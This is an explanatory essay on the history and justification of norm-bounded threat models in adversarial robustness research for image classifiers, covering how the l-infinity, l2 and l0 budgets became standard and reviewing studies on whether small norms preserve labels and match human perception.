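# Why adversarial robustness research adopted norm-bounded perturbations, and how well the reasons held up

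## What a norm-bounded threat model is and how it became the default

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. For example, an image classifier, a program that has learned from labeled pictures to sort new ones into categories, correctly recognizes a photograph of a bus. Someone then changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labels the photograph an ostrich. Researchers have studied this failure intensively since 2013, and most of them have used a norm-bounded threat model, which requires the attacker's change to the input to stay below a fixed size on some mathematical measure of length, called a norm.

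A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that even research with no security purpose needs one, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, if the attacker may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the model will answer "dog", which nobody would count as a failure. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Much of the research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and the defense. This assumption follows a rule from cryptography that designers should expect the enemy to learn the method. A norm-bounded threat model uses a norm to limit what the attacker can change.

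### Measuring a change

An image classifier works on a list of numbers. A color image of 32×32 pixels, the format of a much-used collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10, has 1,024 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 values. Researchers commonly scale them to run from 0 to 1. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, another list of 3,072 numbers, and a norm boils that list down to a single size. For a list with entries δᵢ the general formula is

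$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and three versions of it dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry, add them up, take the root.
- The ℓ∞ norm, which the formula approaches as p grows, is the largest change to any single entry.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed at all. Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count where it was, but the name has stuck.

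Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Suppose one attacker shifts all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files. The ℓ2 length of this change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Another attacker turns a single black pixel white. This moves three values from 0 to 1, so the ℓ2 length is √3, or about 1.73. The first change is slightly larger in ℓ2, but the second is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞, which measures only the largest change to any single value.

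| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift all values by 8/255 | 3,072 values (1,024 pixels) | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 3 values (1 pixel) | 1.73 | 1 |

The white pixel and the uniform shift have nearly the same Euclidean length. The white pixel is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞, and the uniform shift is about a thousand times larger in ℓ0.

The norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original is at most ε, the attacker's budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the uniform shift but not the white pixel. An ℓ0 budget of one pixel does the reverse, and an ℓ2 budget of 1.75 allows both. The meaning of a budget therefore depends on the norm and, for ℓ2, on the size of the image. On a 224×224 color image, the same shift of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2, far over the budget of 1.75.

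With a norm and a budget in hand, one can say what it is for a model f to be robust. The robust error is the share of test inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong output:

$$\text{robust error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The innermost term, the indicator **1**, equals 1 when the model's answer differs from the correct label y. The maximum equals 1 if at least one point in the ball produces such an error. The expectation averages this worst case over images from the data, so a model with a low robust error may still be vulnerable on a few particular inputs. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation, robust error can never fall below ordinary error.

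Computing that maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. An attack that finds errors on 40% of the images shows that robust error is at least 40%, and a better attack may raise that lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output on a given input. Certificates for correctly classified images give an upper bound on robust error.

The formula compares every output with y, the label of the *original* image, so it assumes that y is still the right answer everywhere in the ball. A change is imperceptible if a person comparing the two inputs cannot notice it, and label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. A label-preserving change can be visible. For example, a thick black frame around a photograph of a cat is easy to see, but the photograph still shows a cat. Checking the label at a new point would require an oracle,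 a source of the correct answer for any input, which in practice means human judgment. Nobody can ask a person about every point in a ball, so evaluators reuse the original label.

### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the norm-bounded threat model, and early work on spam and malware described attackers by their goals and costs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the spammer as a player who stops altering a message when the alterations cost more than getting past the filter is worth. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) set a maximum distance in its attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, but the distance was meant to reflect the attacker's effort or cost.

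The line of research that made small perturbations famous started somewhere else. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, the people behind it were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, and went looking for the smallest change to an image that would alter the answer. They expected to see the background change, or the shape of the object. Instead the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the results "adversarial examples" and stated the search as an optimization problem. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l:

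$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

where m is the number of values in the image. They could not solve this exactly, so they used a standard optimizer to trade the size of the change against the model's loss, the quantity that training drives down and that measures how far an output is from a given label. The search succeeded on every network and every image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel brought two small networks down to 0% accuracy. Random noise many times stronger left the digits hardly readable to a person, and yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

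There is no budget anywhere in that problem. The size of the change is what comes out at the end.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reversed the earlier approach by fixing the perturbation's size in advance, as an ℓ∞ budget ε, and measuring how often the model failed. They justified the ℓ∞ norm by the limited precision of digital images. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once to find the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value, then moves every value by exactly ε in its own direction. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. Unlike distances, these error rates can be compared directly with the ordinary error rate.

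*AttackBench* (2024) uses the current names for the two kinds of attack, minimum-norm and fixed-budget. If r(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong on x, then the robust error at budget ε is the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε. Knowing r(x) for every input would therefore give the robust error at every budget. A fixed-budget attack estimates the robust error at one budget.

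The choice of budget can change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose model A has a minimum ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 on half of its test images and 20/255 on the other half, while model B has 7/255 on all of them. Model A has the larger average distance, 11/255 against 7/255. It also has the lower robust error at a budget of 8/255, 50% against model B's 100%. At a budget of 6/255, model A's robust error is still 50%, but model B's is 0%.

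Minimum-norm attacks have to solve a harder problem than fixed-budget attacks, because they must both find an error and shrink the perturbation that causes it, and the condition "the model is wrong" has no gradient to follow. They are also less suited to testing security. Biggio and colleagues argued that a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker will use the available budget to cause a confident mistake. Biggio and Roli went further and listed the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed among the field's misconceptions. They considered minimal perturbations useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but thought a security assessment should let the attacker maximize confidence at a series of budgets and plot the whole curve. The field adopted the fixed budget but was less thorough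 about plotting the curve.

### How the convention spread

By 2016, researchers were using all three norms. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner traced ℓ2 to Szegedy and colleagues, ℓ∞ to Goodfellow and colleagues, and ℓ0 to Papernot and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues had also proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first and had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built a new attack for each norm that searched for the smallest change, and all three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images.

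They wrote that no distance perfectly measures what people see as similar, and they declined to say which of the three norms was best. They used all three because most earlier work had used one of them and because the defense's designers had made their claims in terms of two. For ℓ0, they counted changed pixels rather than changed color values. This practice of reusing earlier norms seems to be a large part of how the convention took hold. A fair refutation of a defense has to use the norms its designers chose, so the same norms pass from one paper to the next without anyone having to argue for them again.

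Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then used the ball to define a training objective. They allowed perturbations within an ℓ∞ ball around each training image and looked for parameters that keep the loss low at the worst point of each ball. They searched for high-loss points with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and returns to the ball after each step. Training a model on perturbed inputs generated against its current parameters is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with their one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues credited two earlier papers with versions of the worst-case objective.

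Their budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the shift in the table above. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, so its robust error was at least 54.2%. They were also modest about the norm, calling the ℓ∞ ball a natural notion that others had recently studied and naming richer measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later work.

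A year later the convention was nearly universal among defenses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed papers that proposed defenses against perturbed inputs and cited security as a motivation, and found that well over fifty of them used the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may add a perturbation with an ℓp norm of at most ε, and wins if the model makes an error. The standard measure of success, and sometimes the only one, was the error rate under such an attack. The count is rough because many of the papers never stated their rules, so the reviewers had to infer them from informal descriptions and from how the experiments were run. They credited a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues with establishing the error rate within a norm ball as a metric, and Goodfellow was also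 one of the reviewers.

The norm-bounded threat model is still the default. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into actions, calls ℓ∞-bounded PGD "the field-standard threat model". Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), defines adversarial examples using a norm ball, but warns that the ball is not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. Imperceptibility and norm-boundedness are still easily conflated. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes but formally defines them as anything inside an ℓp ball, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that these are the same set.

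Researchers have given four main reasons for using norm-bounded perturbations. Small changes don't alter the correct label, so evaluators can reuse the dataset's labels. Norms make the mathematics workable for both attackers and defenders. A fixed budget makes defenses comparable because they all face the same attacker. Finally, a model that fails against small changes will also fail against attackers with more freedom, so small changes are a sensible place to start.

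A norm ball can make a useful research problem even if it doesn't describe the limits of any real attacker. Carlini and colleagues, a group that included Goodfellow and Mądry, took this position in 2019. They called the threat model highly limited and a poor match for real-world threats, but recommended working on it because it is so well defined. Workable mathematics and comparable results support only the usefulness of the problem, and would do so even if no attacker had ever respected a norm. The claim about labels concerns images and the people who judge them, and experiments can test it.

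## The argument that small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged

The reasoning that lets evaluators reuse the original image's label throughout the norm ball has three steps:

1. No change within the budget alters the correct label.
2. An evaluator who knows the correct label of the original image therefore knows the correct label of every point in the ball, without asking anyone.
3. So if the model gives a different answer anywhere in the ball, that answer is an error.

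Steps 2 and 3 follow logically if the original label is right. If a photograph is mislabeled, every image in the ball around it gets the same wrong label. Step 1 is a claim about the world, and whether it is true depends on the norm, the budget, the kind of image, and who or what decides the correct answer.

Step 1 also has to hold almost without exception. Suppose a ball contains a few points where the correct label has changed. If the model classifies one of them correctly, its answer differs from the copied label, and the evaluator records an error. Random noise would almost never hit such a point, but an attack might well hit one, because it searches for any disagreement between the model and the copied label, even when the label is wrong.

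### Labels without a judge

This reasoning saves labelling work, because a perturbed image can take the label of the original. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) counted his own phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, because he had gone looking for a strange context that would fool a model. A state-of-the-art model tagged the picture only as "material". The photograph wasn't made by perturbing a labelled image, so it had no earlier label to copy. Someone has to judge each new input of this kind, which is slow and expensive.

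People cannot check the label of every perturbed image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the ball around one image contains up to 17^3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. An evaluator could check only the image that an attack finds in each ball, but that would still take 10,000 human judgments for the CIFAR-10 test set, and the next model would need new judgments because it will fail on different images. Adversarial training would require even more, since it generates new images throughout training.

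In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning, in which an algorithm selects the most informative new points and a human labels them. In their version, a "heuristic labeler" replaces the human and copies labels from nearby points. Gilmer and colleagues later called the norm ball a "label propagation" mechanism, which is probably the clearest short description of its purpose.

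Giving a perturbed image its original label improves robustness only when the perturbation is well chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST digits with random noise added, using the original labels. The networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of fast gradient sign examples wrong, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained on unmodified images. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Adversarial training therefore relies on the original label still being correct at the points an attack selects.

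Virtual adversarial training, a related method described in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), doesn't need a label even for the original image. The model predicts that a photograph probably shows a bird and maybe a plane, the attack looks for a perturbation that changes this prediction, and training pushes the new prediction back toward the old one. This uses only step 1, that the correct label is the same throughout the ball, whatever it may be.

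Many early papers left step 1 unstated. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, which they first posted in 2016, objected that the existing definitions had overlooked the oracle. The usual definition asked for an x′ that lies within ε of x and receives a different output from the model f. The correct answer appears nowhere in it. They proposed three conditions instead:

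$$f(x)\neq f(x'), \qquad d\big(g(x),\,g(x')\big)<\tau, \qquad o(x)=o(x')$$

Here o(x) is the oracle's label, g(x) stands for the features the oracle uses to decide, d is a distance between those features, and τ is a small threshold. The last condition, that the correct label must stay the same, is new. The middle condition also departs from earlier practice, because it measures closeness by the features the oracle uses. A person deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 0 ignores the background pixels, whereas an ordinary norm counts a change to the background as much as a change to the ink. All seven earlier studies of adversarial examples that Wang and colleagues listed had measured the change with an ordinary norm.

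According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work could omit the last condition only by assuming that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, so that nearby inputs nearly always have the same label. This assumption is a mathematical version of step 1, but it is weaker than the argument needs. It ensures that the label of any image not on a class boundary stays fixed within some distance, but that distance can be tiny for an image near a boundary. Suppose the task is to say whether an image's average brightness exceeds 0.5. An image with an average of 0.49 keeps its label if every pixel value rises by 0.005 but not if every value rises by 0.02. Using one budget ε for a whole dataset therefore requires every image to lie at least ε away from the nearest boundary.

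The oracle can also be a program. Wang and colleagues gave the example of an attack on a malicious-PDF detector, where a virtual machine (a simulated computer) opens each altered file to check whether it is still malicious. This gives the correct label however much the attacker has changed the file, so no norm ball is needed. People still use learned detectors because they are faster. Photographs have no comparably practical oracle, so researchers give each altered photograph the original's label.

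### The precision of an image file

Szegedy and colleagues had treated step 1 as obvious in 2013. They expected a good classifier to withstand small perturbations because a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. They called this a smoothness assumption, meaning that the model should give the correct class a high probability within a small enough radius of a training image. Almost any picture has some radius within which its correct label stays the same, but the assumption leaves open how large that radius is and whether the same radius works for every picture.

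An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits and discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is not rational for a classifier to respond differently to two inputs when every value differs by less than the precision of the data. They limited the claim to problems with well-separated classes, which avoids the problem that a small change near a class boundary can change the correct label. Requiring every value to differ by less than a fixed amount ε is an ℓ∞ bound, so the argument gives both a norm and a maximum perturbation size.

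The argument barely depends on human eyesight. If two inputs would be stored as the same file, any oracle that works from the file, human or machine, has to give them the same label. The best-known adversarial example nearly meets this condition. The network GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but after a perturbation with ε = 0.007 it classified the image as a gibbon with 99% confidence. On the network's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, added that the change was made to 32-bit numbers and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

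The altered panda is clearly still a panda, so the example shows that the network makes mistakes where the correct answer is beyond doubt, which is what a research test of label preservation needs. But the perturbation is so small that saving the image as an ordinary file would remove it, so an attacker who has to submit such a file to a real system would need a larger change.

### The case for ℓ∞

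It is strange that such a small change can have any effect at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If w is the list of weights, the perturbation changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε does best to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε:

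$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon m n$$

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A color image of 224×224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, the score moves by about 5.9. In a two-class model that turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, this is enough to change the prediction from 95% confidence in the right class to 95% in the wrong one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and weights of the same size, the score would move by only 0.12.

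The directions of the changes matter as much as their number. If the attacker picked the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be εm√n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than the worst case. This also explains why the networks trained on random noise gained so little resistance to attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main cause of adversarial examples, hypothesizing that deep networks behave much like linear models. It only partly justifies choosing ℓ∞. It shows that an attacker can still strongly affect the model's output when the change to each input value is limited, but not that the correct label stays the same or that ℓ∞ preserves the label better than other norms do.

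Goodfellow's 2016 lecture dealt with that other half by showing three perturbations with the same ℓ2 length, 3.96. One changed the image's true class, a random one left the class unchanged, and the third produced what he called a "rubbish class" input, which belongs to no class. An ℓ2 budget of 3.96 therefore doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, and Goodfellow remarked that 3.96 was small, because he typically used 7. That figure fits MNIST, where shifting all 784 pixel values by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of exactly 7. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 allows that uniform shift, but it rules out perturbations of the same ℓ2 length that make larger changes to fewer pixels, such as erasing one stroke and drawing another.

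The lecture covered several papers, including *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2016 book chapter by David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow. Carlini and Wagner cited this chapter for the view that ℓ∞ is the best distance to use. Two years later Goodfellow supported the same view with measurements on MNIST. He looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes under each norm, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He compared these pairs with a 4 and a noisy copy of it. The table includes a fourth norm, ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

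| Pair of images | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7, closest in ℓ0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9, closest in ℓ1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9, closest in ℓ2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, closest in ℓ∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An ℓ2 budget of 4.8, just large enough to permit the noise, would also let an attacker replace certain 4s with genuine 9s. The ℓ0 and ℓ1 columns show the same problem. Only ℓ∞ puts the noisy 4 closer to the original than any digit of another class. Two ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.3 can overlap only if their centers are within 0.6 of each other. With the 1s set aside, the closest pair of digits from different classes is 0.76 apart, so no point receives two conflicting labels.

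However, the absence of conflicts doesn't prove that the copied labels are right. A point may lie near only one digit in the dataset and still look to a person like a different digit, a possibility that later experiments examined. Goodfellow also conceded that the uniform noise example makes the other norms look bad, that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples, and that he mostly wanted to discourage ℓ2. He thought ℓ∞ was relevant mainly to recognizing objects in images. For malware, he would have preferred code changes that preserve the program's behavior.

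MNIST is also close to the best case for ℓ∞. Its strokes are nearly white on a black background, so drawing or erasing one means changing some pixels by almost the full range from 0 to 1. But in a photograph, a distant bird in haze may differ from the sky behind it by only a few brightness levels, and a small budget per pixel might be enough to remove it.

### How budgets outgrew the precision argument

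The sensor-precision argument supports a budget of about one step on the 256-level scale. Most budgets in the later literature were much larger.

| Experiment | ℓ∞ budget | Steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, panda photograph | 0.007 on the network's scale | about 1 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | 0.25 | 64 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 76 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 |

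Goodfellow and colleagues defended their perturbation limit of 0.25 in a footnote. They wrote that MNIST images are essentially binary, since each pixel records either ink or no ink, so a classifier should handle changes within a range of width 0.5. They added that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This is still an argument about precision, but it now relies on the information each pixel carries, about one bit, rather than the 8 bits used to store it.

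The same footnote's reasoning can extend to the later budget of 0.3. At that budget, ink can fade from 1 to 0.7 and blank background can rise from 0 to 0.3, leaving a clear gap between them. The reasoning works for any budget below 0.5, the point at which an attacker could turn every pixel the same gray and erase the digit. It is weakest at the edges of strokes, where real MNIST pixels take intermediate values. It also implies that the test is easier than it sounds, because a program that rounds every pixel to black or white would undo all such changes to a truly binary image without knowing anything about digits.

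Some indirect evidence suggests that labels copied to images perturbed by up to 0.25 are mostly right. If many of them were wrong, training on them should make a model worse on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where adversarial training cut the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But their attack took a single step and would have missed many of the worst perturbations within that limit. By 2018 Goodfellow reported that the strongest defenses tended to lose accuracy on unaltered images. Wrong labels are only one possible cause of that loss, so neither result is strong evidence about whether the copied labels are right.

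No comparable argument supports the budgets used on photographs. For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 without giving a reason, and they had rescaled the data, so the figure isn't directly comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. Mądry and colleagues argued briefly for the ℓ∞ norm but not for a particular budget. A budget of 8/255 is eight times the precision of the file, which can record all 17 levels an attacker can choose from. The pixels of a photograph aren't binary either. Both versions of the precision argument therefore fail here, which leaves the belief that people would still give the altered picture the same label.

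Two proponents, Goodfellow and Papernot, wrote in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) that researchers use small norm balls because human observers agree that all the points inside have the same class. They called these neighborhoods "somewhat arbitrary and conservative", since the true region of constant class is presumably larger and less regular. Step 1 thus began as something close to a fact about file formats and became an empirical claim about human judgment that needs to be checked again for each dataset and perturbation budget.

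Budgets grew partly by design. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that ε should be as large as possible while still preserving classes, so that the test covers more of the input space. He called it a common misconception that perturbations were meant to be imperceptible. Ideally, he said, researchers would test models on every possible input, but they used the ball because they had a way of getting labels there. His view allows visible perturbations, and Gilmer and colleagues noted that the perturbations in more recent work were usually large enough to see.

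Even the larger balls cover very little of the space of possible images. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 around an MNIST digit takes up at most 0.6^784 of it, or about one part in 10^174, and adding up the balls around all 60,000 training images hardly changes that. Images far outside these balls can also keep the correct label. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by changing only background pixels more than two pixels from any bright one. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A norm ball large enough to include these images would also have included images of other digits.

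This result fits a theorem by Wang and colleagues, who proved that a single unnecessary feature, one the classifier uses and the oracle doesn't, can be enough to make a classifier non-robust by their definition. When the oracle is a person reading a digit, the background contains hundreds of such features. No choice of ε fixes this, because the same radius applies to the background and the ink. Reducing ε to keep changes to the ink from altering the label excludes even more of the harmless background changes from the test.

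### Imperceptible, label-preserving and unsuspicious changes

Step 1 requires only that changes preserve the label. Many papers conflated this with two other properties, that nobody can see the change and that the altered input arouses no suspicion, but each of the three can occur without the others. Gilmer and colleagues drew similar distinctions when they classified attackers by what they are allowed to do.

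Suppose the program that sorts pictures by average brightness receives a picture of television static just below its threshold. Adding 1/255 to every value raises the average above the threshold. The change is imperceptible, and the static looked odd to begin with, but the correct label flips. Imperceptible changes rarely flip the correct label when people supply the labels, because a person who can't tell two pictures apart has no grounds for labeling them differently. Such flips occur when something other than human vision determines the correct label.

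Gilmer and colleagues used the illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match as an example of how a video can be visibly altered and keep its label. To evade software that detects copyrighted video, the pirate crops the picture or films it off a television screen. Viewers put up with the alteration, and a human moderator would spot it at once, but the video still shows the same match.

Suppose a forger neatly turns the 1 on a handwritten check into a 7. The correct reading has changed, and anyone comparing the two versions would see the difference, but a bank teller who never saw the original has no reason to be suspicious. Whether an input looks suspicious depends on the finished input and its surroundings, so the attacker may not need a starting image, and distance from one may be irrelevant.

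Gilmer and colleagues found that the usual norm-ball rules did not properly fit any of their categories of attacker. The closest was an attacker who must produce an input that a person cannot distinguish from the original, which is a stricter requirement than the one in step 1. They agreed that a small enough norm guarantees this, but considered norms a poor measure of what people see.

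## Whether a small norm means that people see no difference

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether the difference between two images must have a small norm for them to look alike, and whether a small norm is enough to ensure that they do. If a small norm isn't necessary, some unnoticeable changes lie outside the norm ball, and a defense built around the ball leaves them untested. If it isn't sufficient, the ball also contains changes that people would notice.

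The researchers who popularized the norms had admitted that they match human perception imperfectly. Mądry and colleagues still meant their ℓ∞ ball to capture perceptual similarity. Carlini and Wagner passed "no judgement" between the norms, but relied on earlier work for the view that norms approximate human perception reasonably well. The earlier work offered little support for this view. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with over 100 citations, that used pixel norms in attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no justification.

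### Changes that people miss but norms count as large

A norm compares two images pixel by pixel. If a pattern moves one column to the right, the norm includes the change in brightness at every pixel where the old and new patterns differ, even though a person sees the same pattern.

Suppose a 32×32 image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white. Sliding it one pixel sideways leaves the stripes looking the same but changes all 3,072 values from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √3,072, or about 55.4, which are the largest possible for an image of this format. Photographs are less extreme, but most contain edges, and a one-pixel shift changes the pixels beside a sharp edge by the full contrast across it. A small rotation has the same effect, though unevenly, since turning a 32×32 image by 5 degrees hardly moves the center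 but moves the corners by about two pixels.

Sharif and colleagues measured two such cases, photographs of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier. This changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image. The ℓ2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distance at least 0.87, about 9 and 28 times the distances produced by changing every value by 8/255. Raising the budget to include such images would not solve the problem, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to erase any picture.

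### Changes that people notice but norms count as small

Image quality researchers knew about the opposite failure before adversarial examples became popular. In *Mean Squared Error: Love It or Leave It?* (2009), Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik showed altered copies of one photograph that all had about the same mean squared error (the squared ℓ2 distance from the original, divided by the number of values). A copy with stretched contrast looked almost as good as the original, while blurred and heavily compressed copies looked badly damaged.

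Perturbations with the same norm can differ in how visible they are, because a norm doesn't depend on where the changes fall. Shuffling the entries of δ around the image leaves every ℓp norm unchanged, but can turn a gentle change in lighting into speckle. Nor does the norm depend on the image being changed, so the same speckle has the same size on a clear sky, where it stands out, as on dense leaves, where it doesn't. In an extreme case from *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018), changing a single pixel, less than 1% of the image in ℓ2 norm, makes a 6 look like a 5.

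Sharif and colleagues tested whether people would mislabel images whose distances from the originals were like those in adversarial research. They ran three online studies, one for each of the usual norms, with 399 participants in total. (The abstract of the workshop version gives 299, but the groups of 201, 99 and 99 in the full text add up to 399.) Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

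In each study, one group saw unaltered images, another saw versions altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw versions altered to fool both. The two kinds of altered images were about the same distance from the originals. The networks were the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Mądry and colleagues had published. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so the studies compare accuracy between groups and do not measure how often one person gave two versions different labels. Sharif and colleagues reasoned that if separate groups disagree about what two images show, the images can't look alike.

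In the ℓ0 study, an existing attack fooled the network by changing an average of 4.90% of the pixels in MNIST digits. A team member then edited the 75 original digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's output, until both people and the network would probably misclassify them. These edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784.

The other two studies used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs each. In both, the researchers controlled the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. In the ℓ2 study, they used an algorithm from Wang, Bovik and two colleagues to find starting images at a fixed distance from the original with either a high or a low SSIM. This applied Wang and Bovik's demonstration to adversarial examples. The table gives the share of labels that participants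 got right.

| Study | Distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits were easy to read, but people read them as other digits. Average confidence was 4.19, against 4.47 for the unaltered digits, and the majority answer was right for none of the 75. Confidence fell to about 3 on the photographs altered to fool both, which suggests that people were struggling with a degraded image more than seeing a different object.

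The two CIFAR-10 distances were large. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted ℓ2 limit in the literature, so they chose 6. They took 0.1 for ℓ∞ from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had scaled their data differently. Both distances are more than three times the size of a uniform shift of 8/255, the budget most later work used. The studies therefore show that a norm doesn't guarantee similarity at these distances, but they don't show that people mislabel CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but added that lower thresholds might also stop attacks from finding adversarial examples.

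Labels are a coarse test of perception, because people can see a change long before it alters the label they give. Sen and colleagues measured visibility directly by showing people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and asking them to strengthen a change step by step with an arrow key until they could just notice it. The study tested ten kinds of change on each photograph, and 42 of the 68 participants passed the attention checks. If some ℓp norm measured visibility, all the just-noticeable versions of the panda would be equally far from the original in that norm.

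Changes that people could just notice differed widely in norm. The median participant noticed a change to a central square of 101×101 pixels when each value had moved by 6 steps out of 255, which is within a budget of 8/255. When the change affected only the red values of 288 scattered pixels, the median participant noticed it only at 57.5 steps, an ℓ∞ norm almost ten times as large. The ℓ2 norm also varied. On the macaw image, an adversarial perturbation became visible at an ℓ2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, while a fade that moved every value toward mid-gray became visible only at about 4,402.

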